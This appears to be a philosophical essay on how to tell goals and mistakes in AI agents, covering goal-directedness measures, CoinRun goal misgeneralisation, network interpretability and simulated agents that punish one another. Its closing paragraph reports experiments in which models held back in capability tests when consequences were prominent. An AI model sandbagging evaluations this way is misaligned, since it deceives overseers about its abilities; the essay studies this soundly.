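DeepMind knew what it had rewarded AlphaGo for, but someone who doesn't know a program's history can only observe its behaviour. Dennett thought that this could be enough. He distinguished three ways of predicting a system. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its makers designed it to, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we predict that it will act rationally on the beliefs and goals it ought to have in its situation. People who play against a chess program usually take the intentional stance, expecting it to save its queen, because they can't calculate its next move from its circuits.

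On Dennett's view, having goals is little more than being predictable in this way. A mistake is then something a rational system with those beliefs and goals wouldn't have done, so a system could make mistakes without a practice, ancestors or any sense that something is wrong. But each mistake is also a failed prediction. If a chess program gave away its queen in every game, we would start to doubt that it was trying to win. So we need a way to weigh the successful predictions against the failures.

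### A score for goals

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. On their definition, a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its choices well by supposing that it optimises for that outcome. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a candidate goal and give each outcome a value. For a mouse that might want cheese, getting the cheese could be worth +1 and missing it −1.
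2. Build a range of models of a system with this goal, one for each possible level of success. Apart from its level of success, each model is as random as possible, so that it adds no further assumptions.
3. Find the model that best predicts the system's actual choices, and compare its predictions with random guessing.

In simplified notation, the score is:

MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(D | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

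MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. D is a choice, s is the information the system uses to make it, and n is the number of options. m(D | s) is the probability that model m gives to the choice. The sum runs over all the choices, E averages over what the system actually does, and "max" picks out the best model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a system chooses between two branches and takes the marked one 90% of the time. The best model gives the marked branch a probability of 90%, so its average log probability is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.693, which is about 0.37 nats lower.

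| How often the system takes the marked branch | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 87.4%, like the black garden ants at the fork | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

A system that never takes the marked branch is just as predictable, so it also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could put a minus sign in front of such scores.

Now suppose the marked branch always leads to food. "Take the marked branch" and "reach the food" then give the same values to the same choices, so they produce the same models and the same score of 0.37. More trials of this kind won't separate them. But if we move the food to the unmarked branch in half the trials, and the system still takes the marked branch 90% of the time, it reaches the food in 90% of one half and 10% of the other, or 50% overall. "Take the marked branch" still scores 0.37, but "reach the food" now scores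 0. An experiment can therefore solve this small case of gerrymandering, but only if someone thinks of moving the food.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if a choice can affect a later outcome only through some earlier state, the system scores at least as high for the earlier state as for the outcome. Researchers can therefore test whether a system has any goals without waiting to see its distant effects, but it is harder to tell whether the system cares about the outcome or only about the means.

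Even a perfect performance can leave the goal unclear. In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell, since success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. But the score stayed high when they searched for the goal that best predicted the behaviour. The systems always went to the nearest goal squares, as if reaching only those squares were the goal. By that narrower standard, reaching one of the further goal squares would have been a failure, although it would have been rewarded as a success.

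The score also depends on which outcomes we consider. Any system that never chooses at random gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, and it could never fail at that goal. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over outcomes in the world and leaving out the system's own actions. They treat the score as a measure of the evidence those outcomes provide, so a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal.

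### The coin at the end of the level

An early experiment with trained agents shows what can happen when the mark and the food are separated. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated many different levels, so memorising one route was no use, but during training the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

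The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still handled the enemies and obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a loss of ability, in which an agent gets stuck or behaves erratically in a new setting.

The agent didn't ignore the coin completely, since it missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible. Agents also went past the coin much less often when it was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels.

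"Run to the end" is ambiguous, because the agent might have been heading for the wall or just moving right. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it carried on through, so it was just moving right. But the agent learns from another part of the system, the critic, which learns to estimate how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them, so neither part had learned to look for the coin.

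Whether the agent made a mistake depends on the standard. It failed by its designers' goal, and it earned little of the reward it had received in training. If its goal was to move right, it succeeded. *Foundations of human spatial problem solving* distinguishes errors against a rule from errors against a goal. An error against a rule is a failure to produce the action that the situation calls for, whatever happens afterwards. An error against a goal is a failure to bring about the desired result, which a goal-directed system can detect and correct. Running past a coin does not break the rule "keep going right", but if the agent's goal were to get the coin, we would expect it to turn back.

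Goals and beliefs explain behaviour only together, so we can often keep attributing a goal to an agent by changing the beliefs we attribute to it. One could say, for example, that the CoinRun agent wanted the coin but wrongly believed that coins are always at the end. *GOALIATH* reports that the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson call a behaviour goal-directed only if there is evidence both that the agent knows how its behaviour leads to the outcome and that it wants the outcome. The CoinRun agent passed coins on the way and didn't stop at the wall where they had always been. To maintain that it wanted the coin, we would have to keep adding odd beliefs.

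The agent's training suggests instead that its goal was the coin. It was rewarded for touching the coin, not for reaching the wall, much as male hoverflies became ancestors by catching females and not pebbles. The reward for coins therefore helps to explain why the agent runs to the right. If that is enough to make a goal the system's own, as it seemed to be for AlphaGo and winning, then the coin was this agent's goal and it failed. But what shaped a system's behaviour may not guide it now. Langosco and colleagues point out that people care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible, although evolution selected for descendants. We wouldn't tell a happy couple without children that they had failed by their own standards. The CoinRun agent similarly failed at what its training selected for, but its behaviour doesn't show that getting the coin was its own standard.

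### What later agents learned

Later researchers found several ways to get agents to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents could reach coins placed anywhere if the coins in training were spread over the last 20% of each level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels and came to go for the coin, even though it received no information about reward there.

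Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain that in ordinary training an agent can pursue a substitute goal everywhere and lose hardly any reward, if levels that separate that goal from the intended one are rare enough. Their method therefore searches for levels in which the agent does much worse than it could. If a mouse ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, the method will move the cheese away from the corner. They prove that an ideal version of this training prevents the agent from learning the substitute goal, within the range of levels the training can use. Existing versions reduced the problem but did not always prevent it. The method also needs a reliable reward for the right goal in the unusual levels, so someone still has to supply the standard.

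Which substitute an agent learns depends partly on the agent. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it mostly relied on colour, like the parrot that says "green". Brown and Young found that their agents tended to rely on shape more than colour (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

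Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects such as red crosses or black rings in small mazes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which it reached first. Nothing in the training required consistent preferences between these objects. But when the researchers gave each object a single score for each agent, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents trained to seek one object and then another kept some attraction to the first.

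These preferences are regular enough for Dennett's strategy to work well, but they don't determine what an agent should have done. Suppose an agent learns to seek red crosses and then black rings, and in a new maze it chooses a red ring over a black cross. We may be able to predict this from its training, but neither choice is the one correct way to continue from what it learned.

### This cheese or any cheese

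Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with odd cases for MacDermott and colleagues' measure. If a mouse looks for cheese in a maze that has none, no route is better than another, so a determined search looks like random wandering. A stone that craves cheese can't move, so its best behaviour is the same as its worst. A mouse that collects black holes ends up in the black hole whichever way it goes.

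These cases are a weak objection to the measure. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is 0 whenever a system's choices can't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that if no behaviour could score higher than 0, then every behaviour in the empty maze is equally goal-directed. But a random chooser also scores 0, and a score of 0 means only that the behaviour provides no evidence of a goal. We can test whether the mouse wants cheese by putting some in the maze.

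In another case, two mice can each smell the cheese and watch each other. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other can't tell whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To predict either mouse, we have to consider what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it. The number of calculations grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This makes it very hard in practice to measure the goals of interacting agents, but it doesn't show that the mice have no definite goals. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that a failure to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

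Their problem of granularity is more fundamental. We can always add a condition to the description of a goal and ask whether the system wants that too. If a mouse heads for some cheese, its goal might be to eat that piece, to eat any cheese, or to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later. It might be just as satisfied with cream cheese, or want only the protein. Similarly, a tennis player who wants to win may or may not want to win within an hour.

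Experiments can answer some of these questions, as the permeable wall did in CoinRun, but there will always be finer ones. Some answers are still better than others, and we can call a result a failure without settling every detail of the goal, as long as the result falls outside all the plausible versions. Someone who says she wants cheese may never have considered whether she would accept cream cheese, and there may be no fact about it, but she has still failed to get what she wanted if she comes home with soap.

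Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness reveals only a relation between a system and the framework we use to model it. They add that anyone who follows Dennett should accept this, because he allows several equally valid interpretations of the same behaviour. This seems right, but a relation can still be objective. We choose which goals to compare, but our preferences don't affect how well each goal predicts the agent's behaviour. For example, "get the coin" predicted the CoinRun agent's behaviour badly once the coin had moved. The measure can show which goal best predicts the agent's behaviour, but not which goal was the agent's standard.

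Some philosophers of biology think living things have standards that don't depend on an observer. *Biological mistake theory and the question of function* treats organisms' mistakes this way because organisms can fail to survive, reproduce or flourish. According to *Mistakes in action*, an organism starts and stops a goal-directed action in response to markers for the goal, not to the goal itself. For the CoinRun agent, the end of the level was such a marker for the coin. But an animal that follows a misleading marker may go hungry, while nothing comparable happened to the agent when it missed the coin.

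### Looking inside the network

When behaviour doesn't settle what an agent's goal is, its internal mechanism may. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, traces the choice between these two kinds of evidence to two philosophers in the 1970s. Donald Davidson wanted to work out a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone, while David Lewis allowed the interpreter all the physical facts. Chalmers argues that we should use the internal facts to understand AI systems. His idea of a goal is broad enough that even a thermostat plausibly aims at 70 degrees. But he warns that finding a concept active in a network isn't enough, because we also need to know whether the network represents something as true or as a goal.

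Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of Langosco and colleagues' agents. During training, the cheese had always been near the top right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Predictions based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, were right in 82.4% of cases, whereas always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4%.

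About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activity followed the position of the cheese. An agent that avoided cheese would need to keep track of it too, so they also interfered with the channels. They replaced the activity in all 11 with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, and this changed the agent's most likely move at the point where the routes divided in 40% of mazes. When the cheese in the other maze was in the same place, the most likely move changed in 11%. By raising a single value out of 32,768, they could often make the agent go to a place they had chosen, though this didn't work for every place. This is much better evidence of a goal than behaviour alone, because it shows something in the agent that directs it towards the cheese.

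Rajcic and Søgaard have three objections to looking for goals inside networks:

- Different systems, or different parts of one system, may pursue the same goal by quite different mechanisms. A probe, which is a small program that learns to read information from a network's insides, may therefore work on one and fail on another.
- A goal may depend partly on the surroundings. A mouse may be looking for cheese although all it registers is something yellow.
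- In their own experiment, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance.

The first two objections count against expecting one probe to work for every system, or a system's insides to settle everything, but not against studying one network closely, as Mini and colleagues did. The probe experiment is also only limited evidence against this approach. Its networks sorted data points and didn't act on anything, so it is doubtful that they had goals to find. Its probes looked at the fixed weights of many networks, whereas Mini and colleagues followed the changing activity of one and interfered with it.

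In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine both kinds of evidence. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through mazes presented as text. On the smallest mazes, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. But when a maze contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves in these mazes were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

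The researchers then used a probe to decode a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. If the model uses this map to choose its moves, many of its errors came from an inaccurate map rather than the lack of a goal. Behaviour alone could hardly show this, since a wrong turn looks the same in either case. However, with only four possible moves, a wrong move will sometimes suit an inaccurate map by chance. Also, in preliminary tests, the researchers could change the model's moves only by altering its activity across all layers at once, so the model may not use the decoded map to choose its moves.

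### Not trying hard enough

Other researchers defend such measures because they are useful. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, whose work Rajcic and Søgaard discuss, wanted to separate a lack of ability from a lack of effort. They define goal-directedness as how far a system uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

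Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give a height of 15 centimetres, and full use of its abilities would give 18. If it builds a tower of 17 centimetres, it scores 2/3. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it does its best.

They tested each model separately on parts of the task, such as finding the height of one block from inaccurate measurements, to estimate what it would achieve if it fully used its abilities. Most of the models tested in spring 2025 fell short of this estimate. All the models measured each block fewer times when this was only the first step of a larger task. One model wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but then started building after measuring each block once. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about them.

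A model that measures too little has made a mistake in an ordinary sense, because it could have done better, but the standard comes from the instructions. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also have learned to finish quickly or keep its answers short, and one measurement may have been a good choice for that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using such measures as practical tools, as long as researchers are open about their assumptions. The two sides therefore disagree more about what the results mean than about whether to use the measures.

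Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to study goals within simulations of social practices, because they think what counts as wanting cheese is open to negotiation. They compare this to training pilots in a simulator. Researchers would place agents in realistic situations with other agents and observe whether the agents persist, respond to norms or intervene in what happens.

As with the height of a mountain, this shows that observers need a practice, not that the agents do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), for example, describes a test of whether AI systems act intentionally, using a definition drawn from American court cases and philosophical texts. But part of the test is whether a system keeps to its goal when someone tries to redirect it, and the system's behaviour there doesn't depend on the courts.

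A simulation would also not solve the problem of granularity, because the researchers would still have to say what goal the agent persists in pursuing. It could provide more of the unusual situations in which two goals would lead to different behaviour, but Rajcic and Søgaard concede that these situations may become outdated as people find new uses for the agents.

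## Simulated agents that punish one another

Researchers built simulated worlds in which agents learn to punish one another some years before Rajcic and Søgaard recommended studying agents in simulated practices. If a practice consists of correcting one another, these agents have something like one, although they have no language. Researchers can inspect these agents and change their surroundings to see what they do, which is impossible with the imaginary creatures with sticks around the chessboard.

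### Forbidden berries

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained populations of 12 agents by reinforcement learning. In each episode, eight of them moved around a flat world for 1,000 steps and collected berries worth 4 points each. Every agent had its own neural network, saw only the pixels around it, and started without a concept of rules or punishment. One kind of berry was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent began earning only 1 point per berry.

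Agents could also fire a beam at one another. The agent that fired lost 20 points and the agent it hit lost 35. In some worlds certain berries were taboo, meaning that an agent that ate one changed colour. The other agents could see this mark, but the marked agent could not. An agent that hit a marked one gained 15 points instead of losing 20, and the mark then disappeared.

| World | Taboo berries | What the agents learned |
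|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | They never learned to avoid the poison |
| Important rule | The poisonous berry | They learned to avoid it |
| Silly rule | The poisonous berry and a harmless one | They learned to avoid the poison faster and more thoroughly |

Without a taboo, the agents couldn't work out what had caused the harm, because it came long after the meal and they had eaten many other berries in between. A hit from the beam usually came sooner than the harm did.

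For a while in the middle of training, groups with both taboos earned more in total than groups with one, even though the second taboo made agents avoid good food and spend points on punishing those that ate it. Köster and colleagues explain this by the order in which agents learn. Agents have no reason to comply until others have learned to punish, and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whatever it has eaten, so a second taboo gives them more practice at punishing. The agents did learn to punish before they learned to comply. They first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then hit marked ones more often, and finally ate fewer taboo berries. Among the 15 populations with only the first taboo, those that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). The correlation was weaker, and not statistically significant, among the 15 populations with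 both taboos.

The experiment shows that arbitrary rules can help a group learn to enforce useful ones. It doesn't show how rules arise, because the researchers built the taboos and the reward for punishing into the environment. Köster and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they haven't shown that punishment would evolve.

### Hitting the wrong agent

An agent in this world can punish wrongly in at least one sense. Hitting an unmarked agent loses 20 points, so firing gains points on average only if the target has more than a 20/35 chance (about 57%) of being marked. An agent that fires at worse odds fails by the standard of its training, much as AlphaGo does when it loses a game it was winning. If training can supply a standard of correctness, punishment here is more than regular behaviour.

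But the onlooker who hit a chess player for capturing *en passant* was wrong in another sense, because he misjudged the move. It is doubtful that the agents judge one another's meals at all. Köster and colleagues also put trained agents, one at a time, in a room with a marked agent and no berries. The trained agent hadn't seen the other eat anything, but agents from worlds with taboos still hit it, so the mark alone was enough to prompt the punishment.

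One could reply that the agents take the mark as evidence of a forbidden meal. Köster and colleagues compare the simulation to medieval Iceland, where juries at public meetings declared people outlaws and ordinary citizens enforced the verdict. But an Icelandic jury could be mistaken, and other people could think it was. Suppose a bug in the simulation marked an agent that had eaten a permitted berry. The others would hit it and collect their 15 points, and nothing they did would distinguish this from any other punishment. The researchers would recognise the mistake, but only because they know which berries they meant to forbid.

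People also have informal rules about punishing, called metanorms. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that these vary substantially between societies. The berry world has none, since no agent punishes another for a bad shot. Köster and colleagues suggest that the penalty for hitting an unmarked agent could stand for such a punishment. They also conjecture that if the environment marked agents that fail to punish, others would learn to punish them. This is plausible, but if the environment marked agents that spared the innocent, others would presumably learn to punish them just as readily. As Brandom argued about sanctions, another layer of punishment doesn't show that the first layer was correct.

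The agents' compliance is also hard to interpret. An agent from the world with two taboos tended to avoid the harmless taboo berry even when it was alone in the room, with nobody to punish it. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes people who comply from fear of punishment from people who endorse a norm and find compliance itself rewarding. It suggests measuring the difference by how much compliance depends on outside rewards. The lone agent's avoidance may not show that it endorsed the taboo, because the researchers had switched off learning for this test and the agent had never had a chance to learn that an empty room is safe. An agent gains 4 points for eating a berry and loses 35 for being hit, so eating the taboo berry gains points on average whenever the chance of a hit is below about 11%. If the agent could go on learning in the empty room, it would probably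 start eating the berry.

People seem to learn norms partly by conditioning, as these agents do. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* describes studies in which adults rated faces or music and then heard whether other people agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, as food or money does. So someone who learns from reward can still have norms, but this doesn't show that the agents have them.

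### Rules with no direct use

The idea that arbitrary rules can be useful came from an earlier simulation. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule silly if breaking it does no direct material harm to anyone. Their example is from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men make far more arrows than they use, keep them warm in smoke and fit them only with dark feathers. One man makes much longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers, and the others mock him. The mockery is evidence that using dark feathers is a rule and not just a habit.

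In the simulation, each group has 100 members, who meet in pairs. In every meeting an outsider may break a rule at the expense of one member, the victim, while the other looks on. Some members always punish violations and others never do. Punishers pay a small cost to signal what they are, and an outsider who sees the signal complies. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the outsider complies and loses 1 when he doesn't. If it is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing. Staying in the group is therefore worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers, leaving aside the cost of signalling. Members don't know the share, so they estimate it from experience:

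estimated share of punishers = α / (α + β)

Here α and β are the numbers of punishers and non-punishers a member has met, plus starting values that represent its earlier confidence. A confident member might start with 30 and 20, an estimate of 60%. Meeting one non-punisher lowers this only to 30/51, or 59%. An unsure member might start with 1.2 and 0.8, which is also 60%, but the same meeting lowers its estimate to 1.2/3, or 40%. The unsure member may then leave a group worth staying in.

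Silly rules help because they give members more chances to observe one another at little risk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups for each setting. In one setting, 60% of members were punishers, but members were unsure of this, and signalling reduced their payoffs only slightly. About 75% of the groups in which 90% of the rules were silly survived for 250 time steps, with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost more members. When only 40% were punishers, members would do better to leave, and groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. When members were already confident about the proportion of punishers, silly rules only reduced their payoffs.

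In this model, all the members know the rules from the start and punishers never misjudge a violation, so mistaken punishment is impossible. The outsiders comply whenever they face a punisher, so in equilibrium no one is punished. The simulation gives a good reason why a group might benefit from arbitrary rules, but it assumes that everyone already agrees on what counts as breaking one.

### Codes without teachers

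A standard might also arise among agents that don't punish one another but need to coordinate. In naming games, agents repeatedly try to agree on what to call something. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) credits Luc Steels and Andrea Baronchelli, among others, with showing that simulated populations can come to share a vocabulary without central control. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported in 2025 that naming conventions also arise among language models. This suggests that a name can become the usual one without an authority choosing it. But language models have learned from human text, which is full of naming and correcting, so they are a poor test of whether a convention can begin without an earlier practice.

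Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, avoided this problem by training pairs of small networks from scratch. Each agent has a private state, 0, 1 or 2, which it sees only at the beginning. At each of ten steps it can stay silent or send one of six tokens, which have no meaning at first. The pair share a reward that depends on each agent choosing actions that suit both its own state and its partner's. For the partner's state, the right action is:

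action = (partner's state + own context + time step) mod 3

The context is a number that the partner can't see, and "mod 3" means the remainder after dividing by 3. If the partner's state is 2, the context is 4 and the step is 3, then the sum is 9, so the right action is 0. The agents chose correctly a third of the time without messages, which is chance, and 91% of the time with them.

Each of the ten pairs developed a different code. When the researchers combined agents from different pairs, messages did not help on average, and in 51 of 90 combinations they made things worse. So a token is right or wrong only relative to a partner, much as a long waggle run may be right in a colony whose bees all read it the same way.

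Wu and Xiao describe this as a language game without any pre-existing language. Unlike Wittgenstein's diarist, the sender can't make a token right just by thinking it is, because the partner's success provides a check. They conclude that the task reward supplies the practice in which correct uses differ from incorrect ones. They say that whether the agents follow a rule or merely behave in a way that fits one depends on one's philosophical commitments.

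The check is real, but it doesn't give a token a single meaning. A token could be a report, "my state is 2", or an instruction, "add 2", and both readings fit every success. The agents also faced something like Kripke's 68 + 57 when the researchers gave them contexts 6, 7 and 8. They had trained only with contexts from 0 to 5, and their actions in the new contexts were close to random. These actions were mistakes under the reward formula, but the agents had learned nothing that extended the formula to the new numbers.

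The partners don't correct each other either. The closest thing to correction occurred when senders received an echo of their own messages, which the researchers sometimes replaced with a random token. After a wrong echo, a sender became about 12 percentage points more likely to send a message at the next step, while its partner's behaviour hardly changed. The response wasn't a simple reflex, because agents didn't develop it if the echo came from a different episode, and it was weaker late in an episode, when the partner had already identified the state and a repeat was of little use. The sender's network also retained the token it had chosen rather than the one that was sent.

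This comes closer to noticing a mistake than anything in the berry world, but the fault was in the channel. If a sender chose the wrong token for its state, the echo would match its choice and there would be no alarm. Like the bees that researchers had moved, the sender could detect a mismatch but not that it had done anything wrong.

An agent can also play a language game without understanding the signs. Wittgenstein described a child who learns to bring a slab when a builder calls "slab!". *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language* (2026) argues that reinforcement could train the child to respond to the sound this way without the word signifying a slab to the child. If that is right, two agents' success in using a code doesn't show that its tokens mean anything to them.

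### When punishment becomes a norm

Joel Leibo, one of the researchers behind the berry experiment, later helped to develop a general theory of how norms depend on sanctions. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, build it up in steps:

- A sanction is an utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval.
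- A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. They take this idea from Millikan.
- A behaviour is normative if a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it, or discourages the alternative, throughout a large group of strangers.

Some norms are explicit, like laws, and others are implicit, like how close to stand to someone in conversation. People can't state a precise rule for the distance, but they agree on who is standing too close.

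By this definition, the berry world may not contain any norms. Its agents punish because hitting a marked agent earns 15 points, and it would earn those points even if no agent had ever done it before. In a naming game, agents choose names almost entirely by precedent, but an agent that uses an unusual name may only fail to coordinate, without anyone disapproving. To meet the definition, agents would have to punish because others had punished in similar cases.

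Even then, we couldn't use the definition to determine whether the group was punishing the right thing. The account of animal norms as patterns that a group maintains has the same limitation. Leibo and colleagues could accept this because they follow the philosopher Richard Rorty in judging a theory by its usefulness, and theirs is useful for explaining why standards of dress or speech differ between groups and change over time.

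In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) start from a sharper distinction between a regularity and a norm. They are interested in how phrases from language models become standard among people, and they give three markers of a norm: people treat departures as errors and correct them, they expect one another to conform, and they write the standard into things like templates and style guides. For example, if teachers adopt a chatbot's wording for their marking criteria and mark pupils down for departing from it, the wording becomes a norm because of what the teachers did, not because the chatbot has any authority.

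| Simulation | Correction | Expectation | Written standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berries | Agents hit marked agents, which learn to avoid the berries | Agents predict their rewards, but perhaps not what others expect of them | Only in the researchers' code |
| Silly rules | The threat of punishment makes outsiders comply | Members estimate how many others will punish | A fixed set of rules that all members know |
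| Paired signallers | A sender may speak again after a wrong echo | Each agent relies on its partner's code | None |

The two accounts disagree about some human cases, such as how close to stand to someone. Nobody has to write that rule down, so the third marker can be absent where Leibo and colleagues find a norm. For the simulations, the first marker matters more. It requires that someone treat a departure *as an error*, and Leibo and colleagues similarly require a sanction to convey disapproval. Both conditions are easy to apply to teachers, who already know what it is to get something wrong, but they don't help us decide whether an agent that hits another with a beam is expressing disapproval or only collecting 15 points.

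Köster and colleagues suggest that we could read the beam as a message to an agent that it has broken a norm. *Punish and Voice* reports an experiment with people that compared punishment, messages and the two together, and concludes that punishment improves cooperation when it also signals a norm. The berry agents have only the punishment, with no separate messages. An agent that loses 35 points may learn to avoid a berry, but it gets no indication of whether the others objected to the berry or just wanted the points.

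According to Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes distinguishes three elements of human norms: compliance, enforcement and commentary, in which people use words to judge what is appropriate. The berry agents have the first two but lack commentary. With it, an agent hit by mistake could point out that it had eaten a permitted berry, and the others could accept or reject this. Researchers could test for some of this without words by letting agents watch one another eat, falsely marking a few of them, and leaving the rewards for hitting them unchanged. If an agent saw a marked agent eat only permitted berries and then gave up the 15 points for hitting it, or gave up points to stop another agent from hitting it, its punishments would depend on more than the mark. Agents in the existing simulation have no incentive to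 learn this.

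## A language model that can explain its rules

The agents in the berry world punished one another but could not explain why. A language model can give explanations. It is a program that learns to predict text and that developers then train further as an assistant. If someone asks why it wrote "fewer mistakes" and not "less mistakes", a current model will state the rule that "fewer" goes with things one can count, give more examples, mention that many good writers ignore the rule, and correct a sentence of its own that breaks it. Kusch denied that ants follow rules partly because they don't teach, justify or negotiate. Language models produce text of all these kinds, so they may have what the ants lack.

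But a model's talk about rules could be one more pattern in its output. Suppose a model gives correct sums and can also describe how to carry digits. Kripke's sceptic can ask what it means by "carry", just as he asked what people mean by "count". A system could also learn to explain a procedure separately from learning to perform it, so it might recite the rule for carrying and still, like Smith, never carry.

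*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies the sceptic's question to tests of language models, asking whether a model that does well on a finite set of new cases has mastered the pattern. The paper recommends checking whether the model keeps applying the right abstraction as testers systematically extend the cases. For sums, this could mean using longer and longer numbers. Such a test would catch a model that had learned only a shortcut. The sceptic would still object that every test is finite, but that objection applies equally to tests of people. So if people follow rules and models don't, gerrymandering doesn't explain the difference.

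### Held to what it says

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that she has 90 days to return a coat, when the shop allows 30. She can hold the shop to the 90 days, but she can't do much to make the chatbot answerable for its mistake. If she complains, it will apologise, but it may still tell the next customer 90 days.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that all conversations with language models are lopsided. Only the receiver enforces correctness, only people are accountable, and what an output counts for in practice depends entirely on what people do with it. Fenoglio draws on Brandom's account of commitments. To undertake a commitment, a speaker must have a position in a practice where others can impose sanctions and withdraw entitlements. Fenoglio calls this criterion positional, not behavioural, so no performance by a model, however good, could show that the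 model meets it.

On this account, only the receiver enforces correctness, but models now check other models' work and often correct the people they talk to. Fenoglio could reply that these corrections matter only because people let them. But positions of authority generally depend on other people in this way. A linesman's flag counts because the football authorities gave him the job, yet he still makes the call. If people confer standing, they could confer it on a model without changing anything inside it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could do so.

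This also limits what the argument shows about following rules. Someone who had always lived alone would have no position in any practice, yet Baker and Hacker's islander, who consults his pattern and corrects his mistakes, seems to follow a rule. Making promises to customers may require having to answer to others, even if getting a sum right or wrong does not.

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, attributes the difference to how models learn. When people correct a child's speech, they treat what she said as a commitment and expect her to answer for it. Training only adjusts a model so that its outputs fit a pattern better. Sambrotta therefore rejects the suggestion that models resemble children at an early stage of learning to speak. He thinks models respond to a different kind of norm, namely which words tend to occur together.

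This describes the parents of a six-year-old better than the parents of a toddler. Parents correct a toddler long before she can defend anything she says. The contrast between word patterns and inference is also less sharp than it looks. A model can better predict how the sentence "The ball is red all over, so it isn't ..." will end if it registers which colours exclude one another. Developers can also reward a model for good answers rather than for choosing likely words.

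Some philosophers deny that models speak at all, because speaking is a kind of action and action requires intentions. A stranger who sends you the wrong way to the station may be confused or may be misleading you on purpose, but they argue that a chatbot that does the same can only have malfunctioned. This argument was more convincing a few years ago. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė et al., 2026) cites experiments in which models with goals and tools held back in tests of their abilities when the consequences of the test were prominent. One can object that the experimenters supplied the goals, but a sheepdog can act intentionally even though people supply its goals.

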